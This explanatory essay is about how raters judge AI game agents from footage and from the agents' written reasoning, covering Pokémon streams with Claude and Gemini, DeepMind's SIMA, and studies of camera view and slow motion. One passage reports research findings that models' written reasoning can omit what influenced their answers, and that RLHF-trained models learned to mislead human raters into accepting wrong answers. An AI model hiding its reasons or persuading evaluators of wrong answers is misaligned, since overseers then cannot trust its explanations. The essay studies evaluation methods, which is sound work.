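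In the game MaNa won, he repeatedly flew a transport carrying a few strong units towards AlphaStar's base and away again. AlphaStar kept turning its army round to meet it and failed to press its own attack. With both sides visible, a viewer can follow the transport through the fog and see that most of the army isn't needed at home. With only AlphaStar's vision, the viewer loses sight of the transport, which could come back at any point, so the first retreat looks reasonable. The later retreats are harder to justify, because by then AlphaStar had seen the same small threat several times and could have left a few defenders behind. Its network also had a memory that ran through the whole game, so forgetting within seconds, as the Bleeding Edge agent does, is a less likely explanation.

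Professionals, fans and AlphaStar's developers made these judgements outside any controlled rating study. Most people discussing the demonstration matches knew which player was the program and who had won, and they didn't all watch the same view. Their disagreements therefore can't show how much the view affected their opinions.

The 2026 StarCraft II dataset described earlier gives researchers a better tool for a controlled study, because it renders each match separately with each player's fog of war. But no study published since 2025 seems to have used such replays to collect controlled human ratings of how well an agent scouts.

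## Language-model game agents: judging with the agent's notes and reasoning in view

DeepMind could display the activity inside AlphaStar's network, but viewers could hardly tell what it meant. Language models such as Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini write ordinary text before they act, and since 2025 developers have streamed games with some of this text shown beside the game. An agent might write that it is looking for a key or that it has already searched the kitchen, and viewers can read this as they watch.

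The best-known streams use Pokémon Red and Blue, two versions of a 1990s game. The player walks around a grid-based region, trains creatures to fight, and gets past obstacles by finding items or talking to the right characters, so much of the game involves searching.

### What the models received and what viewers saw

A language model can't press buttons, so a developer writes a *harness*, a program that describes the game to the model and turns its replies into button presses. The agent's inputs depend on the harness as well as the game.

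David Hershey of Anthropic created the stream of Claude playing Pokémon to see how the model handles work over a very long time, according to Engadget's *Claude isn't a great Pokémon player, and that's okay*. Hershey's published starter program sends Claude a screenshot and facts read from the game's memory, according to Qingze Hu's *I Replicated the Vision-Only Pokémon Run Anthropic Showcased*. On the stream, Claude also kept a knowledge base of its own notes, which a second copy of Claude helped maintain, according to Bradshaw's *So how well is Claude playing Pokémon?* (2025). The instructions reproduced in *claude plays pokemon* told Claude to consider exploring nearby areas or talking to characters if it was unsure what to do. Claude may therefore have been following instructions when viewers saw it drift around a town.

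Joel Zhang, a developer unaffiliated with Google, started streaming Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), a technical report by Google's Gemini Team, describes his much richer harness. It gave Gemini a text map, filled in as the model explored, with a count of its visits to each square. Every 25 turns, a second copy of Gemini criticised its play.

| Run | What the model received | What people could watch or read |
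|---|---|---|
| Claude, 2025 | Screenshot, facts from the game's memory, its own notes | The game on one side and Claude's actions and reasoning on the other |
| Gemini, 2025 | Screenshot with a grid, facts from the game's memory, a text map of explored areas, its goals, summaries of earlier play | The game, with a picture of the explored map above it |
| Hu's runs, 2026 | One screenshot per turn and the model's own notes | Published logs |

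The row for Claude's viewers is based on a description by Eneba, a games retailer. Zhang explains in *Gemini Plays Pokemon* (2025) that the picture of the map was only for Gemini's viewers.

*Research Notes* describes runs of Pokémon Red with Claude, Gemini and OpenAI's o3, and OpenAI's GPT-5 later finished a Pokémon game in 6,470 steps. But developers don't all count steps the same way, and their harnesses supply different information, so step totals don't show which model searches best.

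The screen can also be a poor guide to what the agent used. Zhang once removed all images from Gemini's inputs, and it played about as well as before. If Gemini walked past a staircase that was clearly visible on the stream, it would have been better to check whether the staircase was in Gemini's text input than to assume it hadn't looked carefully.

### Hours spent looking for tea

In Pokémon Blue, a thirsty guard blocks the way until the player brings a drink from a vending machine. In a later remake, the guard wants an item called Tea, which doesn't exist in the original. Several times, Gemini concluded that it needed the Tea, and it spent many hours looking for it or trying to give it to the guard.

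An agent that keeps visiting buildings and returning to the same guard seems, on screen, to be wandering. A rater who reads its notes and reasoning can see that it is searching for something, and that the search can never succeed because the agent holds a false belief. The rater could then judge the belief and the search separately. If the agent believes someone in the shops has a drink, looking there is sensible, but searching the same shop five times is harder to defend, even if the belief were true.

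For the second run, Zhang told Gemini to play as if it were completely new to the game and to disregard what it knew about events and item locations. This seems to have prevented several mistakes of this kind, though it may also have kept Gemini from using correct knowledge. Raters would need to know about the instruction. Otherwise, they might mark the agent down for exploring places that any model trained on game guides should recognise.

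False beliefs lasted because Gemini kept rereading them in its goals and summaries. The harness replaced older turns with a summary every 100 turns and compressed the summaries again every 1,000. A mistake that entered the goals or a summary could take a long time to undo. The Gemini Team calls this *context poisoning*. In one case, Gemini planned to walk in and out of a house in case that made a guard move. A viewer who joined the stream at that point could read the plan but not find out where the idea had come from. To trace it, a rater needs dated copies of the goals and summaries.

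### Claude's deleted notes

Mt. Moon is a cave between two early towns, with a few levels. In the stream's second attempt at the game, Claude took 78 hours to get out of the cave. Bradshaw wrote about the third attempt when Claude had been stuck there for about a day, walking in loops and searching along solid walls for exits.

Then Claude lost a battle, and the game returned it to an earlier healing centre, on the near side of the cave. Claude wrongly concluded that it had already passed through Mt. Moon, and it deleted its notes on the route. Its next trip into the cave would look careless on screen to anyone who had watched the previous day. A rater who saw only the current notes might think that Claude was exploring the cave for the first time. The deletion and Claude's stated reason for it explain the behaviour, but neither is in the current notes.

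*Research Notes* describes a simpler case of lost memory. The model saw a Pokémon Center, got lost trying to walk through the door, and forgot that it had seen the building. The developer then let the models attach permanent labels to places on the map. The labels appeared in the text and on the screenshot, and this kind of forgetting stopped.

But an agent may keep returning to a place it remembers. When Gemini's inputs grew well beyond 100,000 *tokens* (words or pieces of words), it tended to repeat actions from its long history instead of making new plans. Its map recorded how often it had visited each square, so a rater who can see the inputs can check whether they included the earlier visit. If they did, lack of information doesn't explain the return. The Bleeding Edge agent, by contrast, had only three seconds of memory and couldn't have known about a visit before that.

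Raters who know the game may also forget how confusing it is. A commenter on Bradshaw's post recalled being stuck in the first room at age eight or nine, because nothing on the screen shows that the player has to stand on a carpet and press down to leave.

### Four hours on one square

The notes don't always contain the reason for a delay either. On a sloping road in Pokémon Blue, the game pushes the player south unless something is in the way. Gemini got stuck there on a square open only to the north. A person could have escaped by pressing buttons quickly, but the harness spaced out Gemini's button presses. Gemini tried walking, an escape item and a digging move. After four hours, it used a move that flies the player to a town.

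On screen, the character barely gets anywhere. Gemini's text shows that it was trying one method after another, which is much better than repeating the same one. Neither shows why the character was stuck, since Gemini presumably didn't know how the harness timed its button presses. Only someone who knew the harness could tell that a human player would never have been trapped there.

Some long delays were deliberate. After losing to an opponent who used water creatures, Gemini spent over 24 hours training two creatures that were strong against them, then won the rematch. Training mostly means fighting weak opponents repeatedly, so a short clip would show an agent pacing up and down in one place. One line about the planned rematch would explain the pacing.

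### What viewers noticed under pressure

When Gemini's creatures were low on health or had few moves left, it repeatedly wrote that it had to heal them or escape at once. Its reasoning also seemed to get worse at these times, and it sometimes stopped using its route-finding tool, another copy of Gemini that plans paths, apparently forgetting that it had one. The Gemini Team calls this "agent panic" and writes that the model simulates panic. It was frequent enough that people in the stream's chat noticed when it was happening.

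The viewers' observation is useful because it links the text to whether the agent called its route-finding tool, which anyone can check in the log. A rater who saw only the game might have thought the agent couldn't find its way through a cave, when it had managed harder routes earlier with the tool.

The evidence is informal, though. The Gemini Team gives no count of these episodes and doesn't say whether viewers recognised them from the text, the play, or both. Dangerous situations also tend to be difficult, so Gemini might have played worse in them even without repeated warnings. Running the same saved moments with and without the warnings in Gemini's inputs would help separate the two explanations.

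### How raters judged SIMA and SIMA 2

The Pokémon viewers weren't hired as raters, but paid raters judged recordings of DeepMind's SIMA agents, which follow typed instructions in several 3D games. The first version of SIMA couldn't generate text, so the raters had no text from the agent to read.

*Scaling Instructable Agents Across Many Simulated Worlds* (2024), the SIMA Team's report, describes judges who had each played the game in question for at least 16 hours. Typically five judges rated each video. Hydroneer and Satisfactory use first person, Valheim and Goat Simulator 3 use third person, and No Man's Sky allows both. Because the games also differ in other ways, comparing their success rates can't show how the camera view affected the judges.

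The team asked judges to be strict and mark a failure if the agent did something irrelevant before carrying out its instruction, even if it succeeded afterwards. Experienced human players passed only 60% of a set of No Man's Sky tasks under this rule, and the agent passed 34%. Some players apparently failed because they took unnecessary steps. One opened the starship menu when told to recharge a mining beam. The player may have made a mistake or been checking where the beam could be recharged, and the video doesn't show which.

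Neither report gives a figure for how often the judges agreed. The 2024 report says only that a perfect score may be impossible because judges disagree about ambiguous tasks. Using five judges helps a lot if their mistakes are independent. If each is right 80% of the time, a majority of the five is right 94% of the time. But if the rule leads all five to treat opening a menu as irrelevant, five judges are no better than one.

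SIMA 2 can write its reasoning and talk to the user. When told to find a campfire in a game it had never played, it said it would start by looking around, then said it had seen what might be a campfire and would check. A rater who saw these remarks would not mistake the first turn of the camera for hesitation. *SIMA 2* describes human raters watching video of the agent but doesn't mention showing them the agent's reasoning.

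There is a good argument for leaving the reasoning out. In the No Man's Sky comparison, the judges weren't told that some of the players were people. Human players don't produce a running commentary, so showing the agent's would reveal which player it was and give judges an explanation of its play that they didn't have for the people. Researchers could ask people to think aloud as they play, but this might change how they search.

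Some of SIMA 2's automatic tests limit how many actions the agent may take after finishing a task, since an agent that stops has probably recognised that it is done. Some tasks also have a time limit of only three seconds, which leaves little time for looking around. The SIMA Team observed that people more often failed by running out of time, while agents more often failed by exploring badly, but a success rate alone doesn't distinguish between these failures.

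### What the text can and can't prove

An agent's notes and reasoning are different kinds of evidence. If the harness sends a note back to the model, a rater can be sure that the agent received it. Reasoning such as "I'm going to the kitchen because I haven't checked it" is a claim about why the agent acted, and it may be wrong.

SIMA 2's training is one reason to doubt that its written reasoning accurately explains its actions. Recordings of people playing don't contain their thoughts, so the SIMA Team had Gemini Pro write reasoning for a small set of them afterwards, and SIMA 2 learned partly from these examples. The added reasoning had to fit what was visible and what the player did, but the player may have had different reasons. Later training rewarded SIMA 2 mainly for completing tasks and answering questions correctly, which doesn't directly reward explaining its actions accurately.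 The reasoning can still influence its actions, because SIMA 2 writes the text first and then uses it as one of its inputs when acting. When asked to go to the house coloured like a ripe tomato, it worked out that this meant the red one and went there.

Experiments outside games have found that a model's written reasoning can omit what influenced its answer. In 2025, Anthropic researchers put hints in test questions, and in most cases where a hint changed a model's answer, the model's reasoning never mentioned the hint. A fluent account can also persuade people to accept a wrong answer. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen and colleagues trained models on human approval, and raters with limited time then accepted more wrong answers, although the models hadn't become more accurate. Nobody seems to have measured either effect with people who rate game footage.

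The text can also make recalled information look like something the model worked out. A model trained on guides to Pokémon Red may give convincing reasons for trying a particular cave when it is recalling a guide's description of what is there. In *The Brave Wanderer*, Hu reduced this problem by having Claude play a fan-made Pokémon game from 2026 that is almost absent from its training data. Even in a game like that, the text could fail to match the play. A model might start writing that it is blocked much more often without getting stuck more often, and a rater would have to compare the text with the recorded pictures to find out.

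The harness also shapes what the agent writes. In *Further Optimizing the Vision-Only Harness*, Hu reread the code, found that the rule for keeping notes still contained design decisions instead of leaving them to the model, and changed the rule. If a rule requires a list of visited rooms, tidy notes about rooms are weak evidence that the model had its own plan for searching them.

How far a statement should move a rater depends on how often the agent would have written it anyway. Suppose a rater thinks it equally likely that an agent is searching for the key or drifting about, and then reads "I'm checking each room for the key". If agents write this in 90% of real searches and in 10% of cases of drifting, the probability of a real search rises to

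0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1) = 90%

If a fluent model writes the same thing in 60% of cases of drifting, the probability rises only to

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6) = 60%

Raters can't know these rates from reading one transcript, but developers can test particular statements. They could take a saved point in the game, change the note about which rooms are empty, and let the agent continue. If it skips a different room, it was using the note. Zhang ran a test of this kind by removing the images, which showed more about what Gemini relied on than reading its remarks about the screen could have.

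Raters could also judge the video first, then read the text and judge again, with both answers recorded. The difference would show how much the text had persuaded them. In the search for tea, the text ought to change their minds, because it names an item and they can look up whether that item exists.

These runs date from when the models still struggled with the game. Claude has since beaten Pokémon Red after more than a year of attempts, according to *on getting unstuck*. Anthropic has also shown Claude finishing a Pokémon game using only the screen image. Better players make fewer obvious mistakes, so raters will more often have to judge choices that look reasonable with or without an explanation.

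### Programs and models as judges

The first automatic judges of game footage checked for simple signs of success. In No Man's Sky and Valheim, the SIMA Team used software that read on-screen messages, such as a notice that the player had collected wood. Others, including the team behind the 2022 Minecraft test MineDojo, used networks that score how well a picture matches a written goal. Such a network can recognise a picture of a cow being milked, but it does not assess whether the agent searched well for the cow.

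Gemini scores SIMA 2 by checking a whole video against a list of criteria. In the Viking game ASKA, which SIMA 2 had never trained on, the agent at first reached the passing score on less than a quarter of a fixed set of tasks. After several rounds of practice guided only by Gemini's scores, it passed all of them, and its average score was higher than that of experienced players.

Gemini supplied both the training scores and the final ones, so part of this gain could come from the agent learning what Gemini scores highly. The score for directedness, which penalises unnecessary actions, may favour an agent that has memorised where things are over a person who looks around first. But the agent clearly got better at the game. In a separate test, after longer self-practice and with the team giving it instructions by hand, it built a shelter within an hour, getting much further than the original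 SIMA 2 had.

### Several players' views at once

*GameplayQA* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models understand game footage well enough to make such judgements. It has 2,365 multiple-choice questions about recordings from nine multiplayer games. For some matches, it includes synchronised videos streamed by several players. Of the eleven earlier video tests the paper lists, only one uses several viewpoints, and it isn't about agents.

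The 16 models, mostly from 2025, averaged 61.2% on simple questions about one moment in one video, 56.0% on questions about timing and order, and 49.4% on questions that required several players' videos. These scores don't isolate the effect of extra viewpoints, because the videos for the multi-player questions ran for around 90 to 110 seconds, compared with about 10 for most of the simple questions. Errors generally rose with the number of synchronised videos, but the amount of footage rose too.

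| Question | People | Average model | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| What was a player trying to do? | 57.1% | 55.8% | 64.9% |
| How many times did something happen? | 62.5% | 36.5% | 65.3% |
| What did one player do while another did something else? | 88.9% | 59.8% | 81.0% |
| In what order did events in different videos happen? | 77.8% | 38.8% | 65.0% |
| Who did what, and in whose video? | 100% | 49.6% | 85.7% |

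Overall, people scored 80.5% and the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 71.3%. Each row's human percentage appears to come from fewer than ten questions, so individual rows are uncertain. Even so, people did worst on questions about what a player was trying to do, which a judge of a search needs to know. The answer key adds to the difficulty because its "correct" intentions were inferred from the footage and might differ from what the players would have said. Gemini drafted many of the labels, and graduate students corrected them.

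Some models also received too few frames to follow a search. Those that couldn't take in video directly got at most 32 frames, or about one every 3.4 seconds for a 110-second recording, and an agent can look into a room and leave between two frames. A judge has to know the order of events to tell a first visit to a room from a second. GPT-5 mini could answer many questions without knowing the order, since its score fell only from 62.7% to 54.8% when Wang and colleagues shuffled the frames.

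For the key in the house, a judge could watch the agent's view beside that of the character who drops the key. The character's video would show when the key landed on the kitchen table, and the agent's would show where the agent was at that moment. But the judge would have to keep track of who had seen what, and the average model correctly answered only half of the questions about whose video showed what. A model that mixed up the two views here would conclude that the agent had watched the key fall and then searched the bedroom for no reason.

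## Experiments that change only the camera or the playback speed

In most of the cases so far, the camera, game, agent and question all differed, so it's hard to say how much the view alone mattered. Psychologists have come closer to isolating the view's effect by showing people the same event through different cameras or at different speeds. Their viewers judged police officers, footballers and simulated pedestrians rather than game agents, and the question was often whether someone had acted on purpose. Someone rating an agent's search faces a similar question when deciding whether an agent that turned round in a bedroom was looking for something or moving aimlessly.

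### Body cameras and dashboard cameras

Turner, Caruso and colleagues (2019), in *Body camera footage leads to lower judgments of intent than dash camera*, compared how people judge police officers' actions in footage from the two cameras. A body camera sits on the officer's chest and gives roughly a first-person view, while a dashboard camera films the officer from outside. In one experiment, 250 people watched silent footage of two shootings and of an officer breaking a car window. They rated the officers' actions as less intentional in body-camera footage (5.10 on a scale from 1 to 7) than in dashboard footage (5.61). They also assigned less blame and recommended less punishment when they saw the body-camera footage.

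The researchers then staged a scene in which one person bumps into another, and recorded it with both cameras at once. Viewers who saw the actor from outside again gave higher ratings of intent, both in a sample of 105 (3.25 against 2.66) and in another of 220 (3.58 against 2.79). Across all eight experiments, the average correlation between camera and judged intent was 0.30, equivalent to a Cohen's d of about 0.6. With an effect of that size, a randomly chosen viewer who saw the actor from outside would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen viewer from the other group about two times in three.

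Turner and colleagues tested two explanations. The first was that viewers who share an officer's view take the officer's side and want to avoid blame. If so, asking everyone to imagine being the officer should shrink the difference, which should also depend on whether an innocent person got hurt. Neither prediction held. The second explanation was that people see more intention in someone who stands out in the picture. In 393 police videos from YouTube, officers were on screen 37% of the time in body-camera footage and 54% of the time in dashboard footage.

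To test this explanation, the researchers filmed people deliberately doing simple things, such as tipping over a cup or kicking over a bin. One body camera left the wearer's body out of the shot, and another, on the shoulder, showed the arms or feet.

| What the video showed | Intent rating, 308 viewers | Intent rating, 425 viewers |
|---|---|---|
| First person, no body visible | 4.97 | 5.42 |
| The same, with the wearer's name and photograph | Not tested | 5.48 |
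| First person, arms or feet visible | 6.46 | 6.58 |
| Whole body from outside | 6.40 | 6.61 |

Showing the actor's arms or feet removed the difference, but giving a name and photograph didn't. The two body cameras were in different places and the researchers filmed each version separately, so visibility may not be the only cause. But across all 26 videos in the eight experiments, the share of time the actor was on screen predicted the ratings, and adding the type of camera didn't improve the prediction.

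The actors performed all four acts on purpose, so the viewers who couldn't see a body were less accurate. But because the test included no accidents, viewers would have done just as well with a camera that made everything look deliberate. We therefore can't tell whether seeing the body helps people distinguish deliberate acts from accidental ones.

This suggests that raters watching first-person footage with no visible hands may mistake a game agent's deliberate look around for drifting. Adding a hand may not help much, because many games keep it in the same corner of the screen while the camera turns. Turner and colleagues suspect that moving arms matter because they show how an action unfolds, so a hand that stays in place may be no more useful for judging a turn than the photograph was.

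Raters who see more intent in an action don't necessarily judge it more harshly. In the last experiment, 203 people eligible for jury duty in Illinois read a police report about an officer who startled a driver, who then crashed. Those who also watched body-camera footage rated the officer's intent higher than those who only read the report (3.09 against 2.10), but fewer of them would have indicted the officer for assault (49% against 73%). Turner and colleagues hadn't expected this and could only speculate about the reason.

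### Slow motion

Eugene Caruso, who co-wrote the body-camera study, had earlier tested slow motion with Zachary Burns and Benjamin Converse. In their experiment, described in Chicago Booth Review's *Slow-Motion Video Makes Juries More Likely to Convict* (2016), people watched surveillance video of a robbery that ended in a shooting. Those who saw it in slow motion were more likely to think the robber had fired intentionally rather than by reflex. The researchers used the answers to simulate 1,000 juries of 12 people. At normal speed, 39 juries would have been unanimously ready to convict before discussion, compared with 150 in slow motion.

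Slow motion affected individual jurors much less than it affected the number of unanimous juries, because unanimity magnifies small differences. If jurors decide independently, 39 unanimous juries in 1,000 at normal speed means each juror has about a 76% chance of favouring conviction, and 150 in slow motion means about 85%. SIMA's videos typically had five raters, and a majority of five people with these chances would favour conviction 91% of the time at normal speed and 98% in slow motion.

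Samarrai (2016), in *Study*, reports the same effect for an illegal tackle in American football. Viewers who saw it in slow motion thought the tackler had more of a plan and more opportunity to avoid the collision. Caruso and colleagues think slow motion makes people feel that the actor had more time to decide. Telling viewers how much time had really passed didn't remove the effect.

Showing both speeds reduced the effect of slow motion but did not eliminate it. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Can slow-motion video bias jury trials?*, simulated juries that saw both versions were still about 55% more likely to agree on first-degree murder than juries that saw only the normal-speed version.

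A viewer who knows the playback speed can calculate how long an action really took. *Time and video speed perception* (2025) gives the rule:

original duration = duration of the clip × playback speed

A clip that plays for 12 seconds at quarter speed shows three seconds of action, but viewers often misjudge playback speed. In *Speed Biases With Real-Life Video Clips* (2018), people most often thought that clips were playing more slowly than they were, though the researchers warn against generalising from this result.

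*Slow motion bias* (Hüttner, Sperl and Schroeger, 2023) tested whether showing the playback speed on screen reduces the effect of slow motion on judgments of intent. People watched four basketball fouls at normal, half and quarter speed, and rated how intentional each foul was from 0 to 10. Some of them also saw a label with the speed. Quarter speed raised the intent ratings, with a d of 0.48 in the planned sample of 40 people and 0.28 in the full sample of 102. Half speed made no clear difference. In the full sample, people who saw the label gave lower ratings at every speed, but slow motion raised their ratings as much as it did for people who saw no label.

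### What happened with football referees

Referees regularly judge people's actions from replays, so they might resist this bias better than ordinary viewers. In *The impact of video speed on the decision-making process of sports officials*, Spitz, Moors and colleagues (2018) showed 60 tackles from international matches to 88 elite referees from five countries. Each referee saw half of the tackles at normal speed and half at quarter speed. Their decisions matched an expert panel's about equally often, 61% of the time at normal speed and 63% in slow motion.

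Slow motion made the referees more severe, multiplying the odds of a harsher decision by about 2.5. In the statistical model, a typical referee has a 6% chance of showing a red card for a tackle that the panel thought deserved a yellow, which rises to 13% in slow motion. Overall accuracy hardly changed because harsher decisions correct some mistakes and cause others.

Mather and Breivik (2020), in *Is the perception of intent by association football officials influenced by video*, found that slow motion did not generally increase perceived intent. Eighty elite English officials judged 60 incidents after watching two clips of each. They called 53.8% of the incidents deliberate when both clips were in slow motion and 56.3% when both were at normal speed, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Slow motion did make them judge yellow-card incidents as less severe and red-card incidents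 as more severe.

However, this study changed the amount of play shown as well as the speed. Every clip lasted six seconds, so a clip at quarter speed contained only a second and a half of play, and officials who watched at normal speed saw more of what happened before and after the contact. Spitz and colleagues tested speed more cleanly by showing the same stretch of play at both speeds and letting the slow clips run longer, but they asked about cards and not directly about intent. Together, the results suggest that slow motion can change experts' decisions, but doesn't always make them see more intent. There is better evidence that it makes ordinary viewers see more intent, though the effect may be small.

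Mather and Breivik also varied the camera. Half of the officials saw every incident from a wide angle, and the other half saw the same incidents from closer up and a different position. This made no clear difference to their judgements of contact, intent or punishment. Both cameras showed the players from outside, so this finding doesn't contradict the body-camera results.

Slow motion is more clearly useful for checking facts. Hüttner and colleagues found that people spotted the fouls more often in slow motion. Spitz and colleagues report that referees in their earlier study were better at deciding in slow motion whether there had been a foul, especially at corner kicks, where many players are close together. Football's rules for video referees similarly recommend slow motion for facts such as the point of contact, and normal speed for the intensity of an offence. Mather and Breivik think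 this restriction on slow motion could be relaxed.

A similar rule for game agents would be to use slow motion to check whether the hand touched the key and normal speed to judge the agent's search. Slow motion could easily make a rater overestimate what an agent had time to notice. Suppose the Playhouse agent, which receives 3.75 pictures a second, turns past an open door in half a second and gets about two pictures of the room. At quarter speed, the rater sees the doorway for two seconds and may think the agent had plenty of time to spot the duck.

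### The same walkers from different cameras

Camera position can also affect how people perceive movement. In *How much do you perceive this?*, Araujo, Favaretto and colleagues (2019) replayed the recorded paths of real pedestrians with identical virtual people or plain cylinders. They showed 73 volunteers the scenes from above, from an oblique angle and, for some questions, through one walker's eyes.

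| Question about scenes that were really equal | Chose one video | Noticed no difference | Camera chosen most often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which is more crowded? | 70% | 29% | Oblique |
| In which do people change direction more? | 83% | 14% | Top-down |
| In which are people farther apart? | 77% | 22% | None: the answers were spread about evenly |

The volunteers also compared speeds from above and from the oblique angle. Of these volunteers, 64% chose one of the videos as faster when the virtual people were running, and 74% did when the virtual people were walking.

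These percentages probably overstate the effect of the camera. Questions such as "In which video do you observe the higher velocity?" imply a difference, and some people may have picked a video at random, which would explain the evenly spread answers about distance. Araujo and colleagues report no significance tests. They also suggest that people perceive speed and density better from oblique and top-down cameras, but judging the value in one video to be higher isn't a sign of accuracy when the true values are equal.

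Geometry alone makes it likely that the camera affects perceived speed. Doubling the camera's distance halves the on-screen speed of someone walking straight across the picture, and someone walking directly towards the camera hardly moves across the picture at all. Viewers can partly correct for this if they have a sense of the distance.

The result for changes of direction is the most relevant to searching. If people notice more turns from above, an agent may seem to wander more in a top-down video than in a first-person video of the same path. However, the volunteers were watching a dense crowd, and the first-person camera showed only the part in front of one walker, so the effect might be smaller for a single agent in a house.

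### Which view people prefer

Researchers could also ask raters which view they prefer, but that may not be the view that leads to better judgements. In *Streaming VR Games to the Broad Audience*, Emmerich, Krekhov and colleagues (2021) asked 217 people to watch two three-minute videos of a virtual-reality game. One showed what the player saw, and the other showed the player's filmed body inside the game world from a fixed camera behind the player.

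Overall, 134 people preferred first person, 60 preferred third person, and 23 had no preference. The preference depended on the game:

| Game | Viewers | Preferred first person | Understood how successful the player was, first person / third person (0 to 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beat Saber: cut blocks that fly towards you | 67 | 31 | 4.33 / 4.61 |
| Superhot VR: fight enemies from several sides | 89 | 55 | 4.37 / 3.85 |
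| Stand Out: move around an island and shoot opponents | 61 | 48 | 4.10 / 3.16 |

The difference in the last column is statistically clear for Superhot VR and Stand Out, but not for Beat Saber. In Stand Out, viewers of the third-person video also felt more strongly that they were missing important things. Stand Out is more like a search than the other two games, because the player has to travel and look for weapons and opponents.

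The viewers rated their own understanding, and nobody tested whether they were right about what had happened. Many of those who preferred first person said it made them feel part of the game. That is a good reason to choose first person for entertainment, but a rater who feels present in the game may still misjudge the player. The stationary camera also put the third-person view at a disadvantage, and some viewers complained that the player's body blocked their view. A camera that follows the character, as in the Navigation Turing Test, might have done better. Emmerich and colleagues describe recording a separate video for each view, so the play may also have differed between views.

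### When a bias matters in a comparison

A bias in how raters see each clip doesn't always affect a pairwise comparison. If a camera makes both agents look less purposeful by the same amount, the Bradley-Terry prediction stays the same.

The bias matters when the two clips differ in view or speed. Suppose two clips are equally good, but the rater slows down only one to examine a suspicious turn. If that lowers its score by 0.9 units, about as much as the referees' log-odds shifted towards harsher cards, the rater will choose it only 29% of the time instead of 50%. Raters are especially likely to slow down clips that already look odd, so the bias could mainly affect unusual but sensible searches.

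Using the same settings for both clips doesn't remove every bias. Slow motion moved the officials' judgements of yellow-card and red-card incidents in opposite directions. A first-person view without hands might similarly lower the ratings of deliberate searches but not aimless ones, which would make the two harder to distinguish.

Researchers could program one game agent to search a house and another to wander through it, then show both to raters through several cameras. Since the researchers would know which agent was searching, they could measure whether a view made raters more accurate or just more inclined to see a purpose. If each rater saw only one view, detecting an effect of d = 0.6 would take about 60 raters per view, and detecting an effect of d = 0.3 would take over 230 per view.

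### What each playback control is good for

Video annotation tools commonly let raters change the playback speed, step through frames, jump along a timeline and place markers on it. Some also show several cameras side by side. Araujo and colleagues built a viewer that highlights one walker in a top-down picture and also shows that walker's first-person view. Users can stop, rewind and speed up the scene. With a similar tool for game agents, a rater could see the agent turn on the map and immediately check whether the turn brought a doorway into its view.

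The biases below are partly deductions, since the experiments covered slow motion and single cameras much better than markers or side-by-side panels.

| Control | What the rater can check | Bias it may add |
|---|---|---|
| Several cameras side by side | Whether the hand touched the object, and whether a turn revealed a new room | The rater may blame the agent for missing something that only another camera showed |
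| Switching between cameras | A detail that a wall or the agent's body hid | The rater may judge two agents from different views |
| Slow motion | Brief contact, and the order of quick events | The agent may seem to have had more time to notice things and decide |
| Fast playback | The whole route, in less time | Short looks may disappear, so that a careful search resembles wandering |
| Frame stepping | Whether an object appeared in the picture at all | The rater can study a frame that the agent received only briefly, or never received |
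| Jumping along the timeline | Whether the agent had visited the room before | The rater may learn where the object is before judging the search |
| Mistake markers | The exact moment of an error | Other people's markers may draw attention to faults and away from useful looks |

Frame stepping can mislead raters by showing them frames the agent never received. A video at 30 frames a second contains eight frames for every one that the Playhouse agent received. If the duck appears in only one or two of the eight, the agent may never have seen it. Raters could check this only if the tool marked which frames the agent received.

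When several people rate the same recording and the second rater sees the first rater's mistake marker on the pantry visit, their agreement is no longer independent evidence that the visit was a mistake. A tool can avoid this by hiding earlier markers from each rater until they have finished. It could also offer a marker for "learned something", so the timeline doesn't record only successes and faults.

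Researchers also need to know which controls each rater used. Turner and colleagues' software played most videos in a loop but didn't count how many times people watched them. Mather and Breivik found that officials judged contact as heavier when they saw slow motion before normal speed than when they saw it afterwards, though the order didn't clearly affect their judgements of intent. If a tool recorded the camera, speed and viewing order, researchers could check whether raters who slowed down a search judged it differently from those who didn't. Such a difference could also arise from which searches raters chose to slow down, so researchers would still have to assign the speed at random for some recordings.
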